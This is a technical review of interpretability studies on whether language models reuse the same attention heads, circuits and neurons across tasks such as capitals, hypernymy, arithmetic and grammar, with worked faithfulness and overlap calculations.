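A prompt can also state a relation instead of asking the model to recall one. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". The researchers wanted to know whether the model attaches a fact to Beth, such as "her mother is Alice", or keeps a general structure of mother and daughter and links the names to it.

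To find out, they ran a second prompt about Daisy, Eve and Fiona, and replaced the activations at the first mention of Beth with those from Eve. If Eve's activations contained the fact "her mother is Daisy", the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead it named Alice and treated Carol as Eve's daughter, so the activations did not tie Eve to her original relatives.

The name and the role also combined by simple addition:

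vector(name in a role) ≈ vector for the name + vector for the role

If this is right, subtracting a name's vector in one role from its vector in another cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. Qin and colleagues computed this difference, then added it to one person's vector in a new family and subtracted it from another's. The model then answered as if the two people had swapped roles. They found similar results across most of the models and the 14 kinds of relationship they tested, including comparisons of age and networks of interacting genes or proteins, as long as the model could already do the task.

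This is the clearest separation of a relation from the things it connects, but the task differs from finding capitals or antonyms. Any name can fill the role of daughter, and the prompt contains everything the model needs. "Capital of" gives Paris only for France, so the model has to retrieve a particular fact after identifying the relation. A model could store the relation separately and still use different parts to retrieve each answer.

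Even for stated relationships, the model uses different stored information to answer questions in each direction. After the researchers edited a small set of the internal entries linking Alice's role to her name, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it named Daisy as Beth's mother.

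## Running one task on another task's circuit

A circuit is the small share of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task. Researchers can keep only that circuit, disable everything else, and test whether the model can still do another task. This is the reverse of a silencing experiment, which removes the parts one task uses to test whether the model gets worse at another.

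*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for two tasks that look unrelated. In the names task, the prompt describes Matthew and Robert enjoying themselves at school and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", which GPT-2 Medium should complete with "Matthew". In the colours task, the prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. Both tasks require choosing one word from several in the prompt rather than applying a fixed relation to a word.

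The team traced each circuit with path patching, working backwards from the output. Both circuits have three stages:

1. Some heads detect the word that occurs twice ("Robert" or "pencil").
2. Other heads use this to guide the choice. In the names task, inhibition heads steer later heads away from "Robert". In the colours task, a different set of heads collects information about which object the question concerns.
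3. Mover heads copy the word they attend to most into the answer.

The detecting and copying heads are largely the same in both tasks. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) are in both. The names circuit also has three inhibition heads and one negative mover head, which makes the repeated name less likely. In their place, the colours circuit has three heads that collect information.

### Repairing one task with another task's circuit

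GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always named one of the three colours. Its inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. If these heads work as they do in the names task, making them attend to the two wrong colours should stop the mover heads from attending to those colours.

Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

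The higher accuracy is not very surprising, because the researchers used the right answer to choose where the heads attended. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. After the researchers changed the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. Both effects had been predicted from the names circuit, so this part of the circuit seems to work the same way in the two tasks.

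The team also traced a circuit for capitals, using prompts such as "The capital of France is". Nine feed-forward layers build up information about the country, and seven heads then attend to the country and promote its capital. Four of these heads are also mover heads in the other two tasks. The capitals circuit therefore shares 57% of its heads with the names and colours tasks, but only 25% of its 16 components.

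Overlap also changed with model size. In GPT-2 Large, the names and colours tasks shared five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. In GPT-2 XL they shared none, though five of the top ten heads for names still acted as mover or negative mover heads on the colours task. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can use the same kind of step while depending most on different heads.

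### How to find and test a circuit

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so most later studies automate it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers. They started from pairs of prompts:

- clean: "Tirana, the capital of", which the model should continue with "Albania"
- corrupted: "Brasilia, the capital of", which it should continue with "Brazil"

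Each component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so a researcher can replace what one head sends to one later component without changing what it sends to the others. A connection's score is how much the model's preference for "Albania" over "Brazil" changes when the researcher replaces that connection's value with its value from the corrupted prompt.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and measuring each score directly takes a separate run. Attribution patching estimates them all together:

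score ≈ (corrupted signal − clean signal) × slope

The slope is how fast the model's preference changes as the signal changes. It can be close to zero at the clean prompt even if a larger change in the signal would affect the preference, so Hanna and colleagues averaged the slopes at several points between the two prompts.

They then built the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, they added the connection with the largest score, positive or negative, among those leading into the circuit so far. To test the result, they ran the model on the clean prompt while every connection outside the circuit carried its corrupted value. The circuit faithfulness is:

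circuit faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

- m is the performance with only the circuit intact
- b is the full model's performance on the clean prompts
- b′ is the full model's performance on the corrupted prompts, still scored against the clean answers

For capital to country, performance is the model's logit, or raw score, for the right country minus its logit for the country in the corrupted pair. A difference of 6.12 means that the model gives "Albania" about 450 times the probability of "Brazil". With b = 6.12 and b′ = −6.72, a circuit with m = 4.2 has a faithfulness of (4.2 + 6.72) / (6.12 + 6.72) = 0.85. For each task, the team used the smallest circuit it had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

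A faithfulness of 0.5 sounds like a half-working circuit, but on this task it means that the model has almost no preference between the two countries. The point of no preference differs between tasks:

| Task | Full model, clean (b) | Full model, corrupted (b′) | Faithfulness when m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital to country | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 |
| Country to capital | 6.78 | −6.86 | 0.50 |
| Hypernymy | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.25 |

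The hypernymy task is to name a thing's category, as in completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems". Several answers can be correct, so the researchers measured performance as a difference in total probability instead of logits. The task is hard for GPT-2 small, so they kept only the 198 prompts on which it did reasonably well.

### Capitals, countries and categories

Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the prompts of every other task. They divided its faithfulness on the other task by the faithfulness of that task's own circuit, so a score of 1 means the two circuits work equally well there.

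They also measured overlap as intersection over union, another name for the Jaccard index, once for components and once for connections.

The circuits for capital to country and country to capital overlapped heavily by both measures. Their overlap in connections was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 for most pairs of tasks. Each circuit also worked well on the other task. Language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", but GPT-2 small was probably trained on these facts stated both ways, and it seems to retrieve them through similar parts in either direction.

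The results for hypernymy were less consistent. The hypernymy and capital-to-country circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital-to-country task, but the capital-to-country circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy.

Neither circuit does the other's task well, and the two figures are hard to compare directly. The 0.61 is relative to a circuit whose own faithfulness is between about 0.85 and 1, so the unadjusted value is between 0.52 and 0.61. This puts m between −0.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.1 for the full model. At best, the right country is about three times as likely as the wrong one, instead of 450 times. In the other direction, the same calculation gives an m slightly below zero, so the wrong category is slightly more likely than the right one. The asymmetry is still real, because the hypernymy circuit cancels a strong preference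 for the wrong country, while the capital-to-country circuit recovers little of what the hypernymy task requires.

### Why the larger circuit transfers better

The hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, and intersection over union hides this. In the following invented example, both pairs of circuits have an overlap of 0.58:

| Invented pair | Components in A | Components in B | In both | Share of B that A contains | Share of A that B contains |
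|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inside the other | 100 | 58 | 58 | 100% | 58% |
| Equal size | 79 | 79 | 58 | 73% | 73% |

In the first pair, circuit A contains everything in B and should be able to do B's task, while B lacks 42 of the components used for A's task. In the second pair, each circuit lacks 21 of the other's components, so we have no reason to expect either circuit to do better than the other when they swap tasks.

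A large circuit may also help with a task just because it leaves less of the model corrupted. The hypernymy circuit was moderately faithful on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and on predicting "he" or "she" after a profession, though neither task has much to do with categories. The circuit's success on capitals could reflect its size more than a mechanism shared by relations between words. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by enlarging the capital-to-country circuit to the same number of connections and running it on hypernymy.

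Overlap is a poor guide even when it accounts for circuit size. Hanna and colleagues also calculated the share of one circuit's parts that the other contains. This measure reproduced the hypernymy asymmetry but overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as hypernymy and a task about choosing a later year.

Overlap can still mislead because it gives every part the same weight. In GPT-2 small, circuits often need the connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer and can fail completely without it. One automatically found circuit for the names task contained at least 90% of the components that earlier researchers had identified by hand, yet its faithfulness was zero.

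Component overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all pairs of tasks. Much of that correlation comes from pairs with very low or very high overlap, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely transfer and nearly identical ones usually do. Overlap predicts little for the pairs in between. Two variants of the year task, one about prices and one about number sequences, had a component overlap of 0.64, close to the 0.58 for hypernymy and capitals, but each variant's circuit worked well on the other variant.

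### The relation stays outside the circuit

As in other patching experiments, the choice of prompts limits what these results can show. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the city, so a component that represents only "capital of" gets a score near zero and is left out of the circuit. During the test, that component receives its value from the corrupted prompt, which still contains the relation.

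The hypernymy circuit doesn't have to represent "capital of" when it runs on capitals, because the rest of the model supplies that relation. The experiment tests whether the model uses the same parts to carry and look up the input word in both tasks. It could give a high score even if the model represented the two relations in completely different places.

Finding a circuit for the country-capital relation itself would require contrasting prompts such as "Albania, whose capital" and "Albania, whose currency". Running that circuit on antonyms, with a similar contrast between antonyms and synonyms, would come closer to testing whether the two relations share machinery.

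### How much overlap to expect

The connections used for different tasks also overlap little in larger models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) used much the same method on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The median overlap between ten tasks, which again included hypernymy and country to capital, was 0.11.

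The tasks' circuits overlap about ten times more than they would by chance. Two random circuits that each contained 2% of a model's connections, a typical size in that study, would have an overlap of about 0.01.

Circuits for variants of a single task give a more useful upper limit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for prompts that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter but asked for the same thing. The mean overlap between their top 5% of connections ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. The overlap of 0.4 between the capital-to-country and country-to-capital circuits is within that range, so by this measure the two tasks are about as similar as two versions of one task. The comparison is rough because the models and circuit sizes differ.

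Even within one task, overlap did not guarantee transfer. In Qwen2.5 7B, two circuits for different phrasings of a task about which items belong together had an overlap of 0.46. One had a faithfulness of 93% on its own phrasing, but the other reached only 39% on that same phrasing. If rephrasing a prompt can make transfer fail, a failed transfer between two relations is weak evidence that they use separate mechanisms.

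### Consistency and specificity

A task's circuit should also consist of mostly the same parts from one example to the next, and removing it should harm that task more than removing another task's circuit does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani, calls these properties consistency and specificity, and tests both in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. None of these tasks is relational, but the study directly tests whether circuits belong to particular tasks.

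For each task, Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, made up of the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts. The task's circuit then consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as the parts, and once with individual neurons.

They measured three things:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.
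- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the task's circuit instead of random parts, divided by the original accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without another task's circuit.

The table compares the scoring method that Hanna and colleagues introduced with relevance patching, a newer method that calculates the slopes differently. Reuse is a median, and the other figures are means:

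| Measure | Heads and layers, Hanna's method | Heads and layers, relevance patching | Neurons, Hanna's method | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same heads and layers recur across a task's examples, but removing one task's set does about as much damage as removing another's. The neurons are much more task-specific, but few recur. When the researchers kept only neurons that appeared for at least 75% of a task's examples, reuse fell below 2%, and with a threshold of 85% it was effectively zero.

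The pattern also held when the team replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. The gaps were then 1.6 points for heads and layers and 36.1 points for neurons with Hanna's method.

The averages for necessity include some failures. Removing the logic circuit barely affected performance on logic, where some models were already not far above chance. Removing the neurons that recurred in the names task left accuracy unchanged. A follow-up with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the features shared across names examples did not hurt performance, but removing the features that mattered most for each example made the correct name far less likely. The shared features probably represent the layout of the prompt, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. Capitals could work the same way, with some features common to all questions and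 others specific to France or Japan.

### Whole layers make every task look alike

Heads and layers show low specificity partly because there are so few layers. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 feed-forward layers, so 10% of its components is about 24. Nearly all the components selected with Hanna's method were feed-forward layers. Any two sets of 24 layers out of 26 share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are.

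Each of those layers contains 9,216 neurons. Removing most of them would break almost any ability, so doing so can't show which abilities share a mechanism. The random comparison is also unreliable in this model, because too few layers lie outside the circuit to build a matching set.

In Llama 3.2 3B, feed-forward layers are a much smaller share of the components, but they still made up 14 of the 17 components that the circuits for all six tasks had in common. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which suggests that it has a general role.

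Excluding the shared components from the comparison did not reveal clear modules either. In pairs of tasks, the researchers removed only the components unique to one task. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the one whose components were removed. Addition was the exception. Removing its unique components reduced its accuracy by 95%, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

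The scoring method also affected the circuit, and more than the task did. For the same task, the two methods produced sets of heads and layers with an average overlap of only 0.23. When Hanna's method was used throughout, the sets for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

### Attention heads across 19 relations

Counting only attention heads avoids the problem with whole layers. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) takes this approach for 19 relations between words in Llama 3.1 8B, including country to capital and several kinds of category. It studies a mistake rather than the relations themselves. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", "Tokyo" becomes more likely, although the answer is "Beijing". For each relation, Zheng and Shi searched for the 80 heads whose removal best corrected this mistake.

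The measure was recovery, which is 1 when removing the heads restores all of the preference for "Beijing" that the first sentence took away. It can exceed 1 if the correction overshoots. On average, heads found on a relation had a recovery of 1.40 on that same relation. Zheng and Shi then compared each set of heads with the average of all 19 sets on the same test:

| Heads found on | Recovery relative to the average set |
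|---|---|
| The same relation | +0.51 |
| Another relation in the same family, such as two kinds of category | +0.07 |
| A relation in a different family | −0.05 |

These figures imply that heads from an unrelated family still had a recovery of roughly 0.8, so most of the effect transfers. Using heads from the same family raises recovery much less than using heads from the same relation. A single set of 80 heads, found on a mixture of relations, did slightly better than the separate sets, with an average recovery of 1.46. It shared about 33 heads with each relation's own set, compared with six expected by chance.

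The separate sets also did more damage to the model's answers to ordinary questions without a misleading first sentence. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation picks up some heads that help the model answer questions about that relation. If so, a set of heads found on capitals contains a general copying mechanism and some heads more specific to capitals. The experiment mainly concerns copying, so it doesn't show how much of the machinery for finding the right capital is shared.

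### Heads, connections or neurons

The same two tasks can look completely shared or completely separate, depending on what the researcher counts. Suppose that antonyms and capitals both use two heads and one feed-forward layer, F, but connect them differently:

| Invented example | Antonym circuit | Capital circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | head 1, head 2, F | head 1, head 2, F | 3 of 3 = 1.0 |
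| Connections | head 1 → F, F → output, head 2 → output | head 2 → F, F → output, head 1 → output | 1 of 5 = 0.2 |
| Neurons in F | 40 neurons | 40 other neurons | 0 of 80 = 0 |

Real circuits also overlap more in components than in connections. In Gemma 3 12B, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that component overlap was well above connection overlap for every pair of tasks. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for hypernymy and the capital tasks have high overlap in components but not in connections. Part of this difference is built into the measures, because two circuits that share a connection must share the components at both ends, but they can share two components without sharing the connection between them.

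Which of these counts to use depends on the purpose. Heads and layers show whether two tasks pass through the same places, connections show whether they follow the same route, and neurons show whether they use the same units within a layer. Each count should also be compared with the overlap within a single task. Near-zero neuron overlap between two tasks would be stronger evidence of separate skills if the same neurons recurred throughout each task, but most do not.

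Neurons are the better target for removing one skill while keeping the others, though removing them also damages other skills. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55–72% of its accuracy on the colour and science questions. Removing another task's neurons still eliminated 26–31% of its accuracy on these four tasks.

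## From word relations to broad skills

Broad skills such as grammar and arithmetic might separate more cleanly than word relations do, because they differ in almost everything, while antonym and capital-city tasks differ only in the relation. Han and colleagues tested this in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, most of them larger than those in the word-relation experiments.

### Four domains taken from the brain

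They sorted their 46 tasks into four domains, each matching a network that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain:

- language (8 tasks), such as choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject
- formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs
- physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether an object floats or sinks
- social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how someone feels after losing a competition

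Each item is a pair of nearly identical prompts with different answers. For example, "132 − 129 =" (answer 3) is paired with "130 − 129 =" (answer 1). The team kept only the pairs where a model answered both prompts correctly, and only the tasks where it did so for at least 60% of pairs (guessing would give 25%).

The team found each task's neurons with attribution patching, the same kind of estimate other researchers use for the connections in circuits. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the answer depends on that difference. They took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

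To test task A's neurons on task B, they ran the model on a prompt from B but replaced the outputs of A's neurons with their outputs on the prompt's partner. If the neurons for subject-verb agreement also carried the number 132, this swap would push the answer from 3 towards 1.

### How much damage crossed between domains

Swapping one task's neurons cost other tasks in the same domain 25.9 percentage points of accuracy on average, and tasks in other domains 2.5 points. The table breaks this down:

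| Domain | Its neurons, tested on its other tasks | Its neurons, tested on other domains | Other domains' neurons, tested on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most separate domain and social reasoning the least. For social reasoning, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15). The overall average of 25.9 is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 ordered within-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the average is 19.1.

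Han and colleagues left out the effect of each task's neurons on that same task because they were comparing domains, but those results are needed to tell whether the neurons are specific to a domain or to a single task. If disabling the agreement neurons lowered performance on agreement by 80 points and on other language tasks by 20, the neurons would be specialised mostly for agreement rather than for language tasks in general.

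The overlap between the lists of top neurons suggests that much of the machinery is shared. Two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, so most of each list differs even within a domain. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, which is small but far more than the 0.1% that two random lists would share.

The size of the drops depends on the swap. In Qwen2.5 32B, the swap lowered formal reasoning scores by 32.9 points and physical reasoning scores by 14.9. Setting the same neurons to their average outputs lowered them by only 8.0 and 1.8 points. The swap gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, while averaging only removes evidence for the right one. The model can evidently do most of these tasks without the neurons. Whichever method the team used, scores fell more on tasks in the same domain than on tasks in other domains.

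### Similar wording and near-duplicate tasks

Tasks in one domain also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with the skill. Five of the eight language tasks depend on telling singular from plural. Eight of the 20 formal tasks are the same kinds of sum, with two or three numbers written in digits or words. Damage that spreads among near-duplicates is weak evidence about a whole domain. Near-duplicates do not fully explain the result, since maths and code tasks also shared more neurons than maths and physical reasoning did, but an average without them would be more informative.

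Vocabulary could also explain the grouping, because social tasks mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects and materials. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the four domains and 0 is chance, groups based on shared neurons scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for groups based on sentence meaning and between 0.04 and 0.36 for three simpler measures of wording.

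They also found that belonging to the same domain predicted 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations more neuron overlap when they controlled for prompt similarity using the simpler measures, but only 0.14 when they used sentence meaning. The smaller effect is still significant, but similar meaning seems to account for a large part of the domain effect.

None of these measures includes the answers. Layout is also a problem, because seven of the nine physical tasks use a common template with two solved examples. Three of the nine social tasks also have two solved examples, so if layout matters, they should share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other six social tasks do.

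As a further control, the team ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. The domain pattern was weak, and it mostly disappeared when they left out language. They conclude that the modules depend on being able to do the tasks. But the method looks for neurons that make the answers to two paired prompts differ, and GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a reasoning pair. The method would therefore have found little on those tasks, whether skill or vocabulary organises the neurons in a more capable model. The control does show that the procedure doesn't produce four domains automatically.

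### Language and arithmetic

A better way to control for wording is to change it while keeping the skill the same. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared "2 * 1 + 3" with "two times one plus three". They also had models spell out an expression without calculating it, which keeps the input and changes the task. Their ten tasks included three purely linguistic ones: subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", and naming a category (hypernymy). They built circuits from the top 2.5% of connections in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters.

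Most circuits overlapped little. The exceptions were the two versions of arithmetic, and spelling out an expression and its reverse. The researchers then ran each circuit on the other tasks. These are some of the circuit faithfulness scores for Qwen3 8B:

| Circuit from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Agreement | He or she | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
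| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| He or she | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The two arithmetic circuits are interchangeable, so the form of the numbers hardly matters. They also recover almost no performance on the linguistic tasks. Both results support the modular interpretation.

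The spelling tasks fit this pattern less well. The circuit for spelling out an expression reached 0.48 on sums in digits, against 0.60 for the arithmetic circuit itself, although spelling out involves no calculation. Kisako and colleagues suspect that fixing the circuit size at 2.5% lets unneeded connections into the spelling circuits. When they instead used the smallest circuit that could do each task well, the spelling circuits transferred less.

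The linguistic tasks don't form a clear module in this table. The category circuit scores 0.29 on sums and only 0.07 on agreement. It still does much better on arithmetic than on grammar after adjusting for how well each task's own circuit scores. This is hard to reconcile with the single language domain that Han and colleagues describe, though they counted neurons in larger models, and most of their language tasks are about singular and plural.

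Transfer between language and arithmetic is also one-way. The linguistic circuits recover 0.23 to 0.29 on sums in digits, while the arithmetic circuits recover almost nothing on agreement or pronouns. The pattern is similar in the other two Qwen3 models and much weaker in Gemma 2 2B. As with capitals, a score of about 0.5 should mean no preference between the two answers, so at 0.24 the model still favours the wrong sum, and even the arithmetic circuit's 0.60 is only a little above 0.5. The transfer therefore doesn't mean that a grammar circuit can calculate. Producing the wrong sum also requires an intact calculation, which the linguistic circuits may simply be disrupting.

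Kisako and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism for structure, since sentences and arithmetic expressions both have parts nested inside other parts. One task required the model to find the term to calculate first in "6 + 2 * 5", and another to find the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. Neither circuit could do the other's task. But the circuit for finding the first term also did badly on arithmetic, scoring 0.24. The model may not work out the order of operations as a separate step when it calculates, in which case language would have no such mechanism to share.

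### Why some effects run one way

All the circuits in that table have the same number of connections, so size can't explain the asymmetry, though it might for hypernymy and capitals in GPT-2 small. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation for one-way effects in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. They studied how six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse five kinds of request, including harmful, deceptive and sexual ones.

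For each kind of request, the researchers compared the model's activations when the prompt told it to comply and when the prompt told it to refuse. They took the two directions in which this contrast varied most, removed them from the activations, and measured how the model's preference for refusing changed on the other kinds.

A simplified version with one direction per behaviour shows how the effects can differ. Suppose the preference for refusing is h · d, the activation h measured along a decision direction d. Removing behaviour A's direction u (of length 1) from an activation for behaviour B gives:

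change in preference = −(h · u) × (u · d)

The first factor is how far B's activation lies along A's direction, which measures how much representation they share. The second is how strongly A's direction affects the decision. Suppose A and B share equally, with h · u = 2 both ways, but u · d is 0.9 for A's direction and 0.2 for B's. Removing A's direction then changes B by −1.8, while removing B's changes A by only −0.4.

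Large effects occurred mainly when two behaviours overlapped and the removed one was closely tied to the model's decision. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the directions for deceptive requests strongly affected harmful and sexual ones, but the reverse had little effect. Overlap alone was a poor predictor of effect size. The correlation between the two was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, and Mistral Small did not follow the same trend.

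This explanation may not apply to word relations. All five kinds of request lead to the same choice between refusing and complying, and the directions the team removed included part of that choice. In the three smaller models, the average effect on other kinds of request was 91–96% of the effect on the targeted kind, so the intervention was barely selective. Antonyms and capitals don't share a decision like this, though they might share a late step such as copying a word into the answer. If so, removing the parts of a relation that feed directly into that step should do the most damage to other relations.

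Sharma and colleagues call the influential behaviours "upstream control points", but their geometry explains how one behaviour can affect another without being affected in return, even if neither comes first.

### When graded differences look like modules

Selective damage can also appear when there are no boundaries between skills. In this invented example, ten neurons all contribute to both language and arithmetic. Their importance for language runs from 10 down to 1, and for arithmetic from 1 up to 10. There is no gap anywhere in the series, but removing only the top neurons for language makes it look as if there is one:

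| Neurons removed (invented) | Language lost | Arithmetic lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 for language | 35% | 5% | 6.3 |
| Top 5 for language | 73% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Top 8 for language | 95% | 65% | 1.4 |

Han and colleagues varied their threshold in Qwen2.5 32B. The figures are drops in percentage points, with each domain counting equally:

| Neurons swapped | Same domain | Other domains | Ratio |
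|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Top 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Damage to other domains rises at every step as more neurons are swapped. If the modules had sharp boundaries, this damage would stay near zero until the swapped set was larger than the module. The rise fits either graded specialisation or a specialised core surrounded by neurons that several domains use, and four thresholds are too few to tell these apart. Both explanations involve real specialisation, and damage is greater in the same domain even at 5%. But the tenfold difference in the headline result describes only the most specialised neurons.

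Like the circuit methods, this one leaves out whatever stays the same in both prompts, so it is likely to miss parts that every domain needs. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that were highly active on general knowledge, maths, code and multilingual prompts alike. They found 90 in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, out of about 1.2 million neurons, including units in the attention layers. Setting these 90 to zero reduced accuracy to 0% on tests of all four abilities. Setting 90 random neurons to zero reduced accuracy on the knowledge test only from 71.3% to 70.6%.

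A score of zero on a multiple-choice test is worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers rather than lost four separate skills. Replacing the neurons' outputs with averages had the same effect, so it wasn't just a result of setting them to zero. Ji and colleagues also found that these neurons have strong and fairly steady outputs. Those outputs would presumably differ little between two nearly identical prompts, so a search that compares such prompts would miss these neurons.

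Circuits for different tasks also have parts in common. Hanna and colleagues studied ten tasks in five models and found that every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward layers. The connections common to all ten circuits made up at least half of a typical circuit. Leaving out these connections lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so pairs of tasks also share connections that are not in all ten circuits.

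The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model has no modules because its neurons are not specialised. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They compared two tasks that seem to need different computations: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, removing the neurons most specialised for each task gave a score of 0.00 on an index of double dissociation. The researchers then searched for combinations of neurons to remove instead. This raised the index to 0.37 when the combinations had to be at right angles, and to 0.47 when they could be at any angle.

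The two tasks were therefore separable, but each was spread across many of the same neurons. Saha and colleagues report a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models. They tested which sentences lay closest together in each set of combinations: paraphrases should be neighbours in the meaning set, and sentences with the same structure but different words should be neighbours in the grammar set. This test shows what information the combinations contain, but not whether the model uses it. A search over combinations can also fit the data in many more ways than a ranking of neurons can, so its results need testing on new data, as the team did with the recurrent networks.

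So although the neurons for "father" and "mother" overlap heavily, they could still contain separate representations of the two relations. Function vectors already suggest this, since the same attention heads can output a different vector for each task.

### Where antonyms, translation and capitals would fall

Han and colleagues included one relation between words, hypernymy, and placed it under language. They had no domain for recalling facts, so the country-to-capital task doesn't clearly fit any of their domains.

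Hanna and colleagues divided their tasks into formal ones, which concern the correct form of language, and functional ones, which use language to do something else. They classified hypernymy as formal because it concerns word meaning, and naming a country's capital as functional because it needs knowledge of the world.

The circuits only partly followed this division. When the researchers grouped tasks by the connections they shared, hypernymy joined the functional tasks about keeping track of people and objects in a prompt. Hypernymy joined the grammatical tasks when they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, and the two capital tasks formed their own group. The formal group was clearer when they built circuits from neurons or whole components rather than connections. This may partly explain why language looks more unified to Han and colleagues than to Kisako and colleagues.

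None of these three studies includes antonyms or translation. Antonyms would probably count as formal, like hypernymy, though knowing that hot is the opposite of cold is arguably also knowledge about the world. Translation needs both word meaning and a choice of output language. These use largely different attention heads, so translation might not fall in a single domain.

Adding the three relations to the 46 tasks would be fairly simple, but the result would depend on whether the paired prompts differed in the word or in the relation. The antonym task could fall in a different domain depending on which was used.
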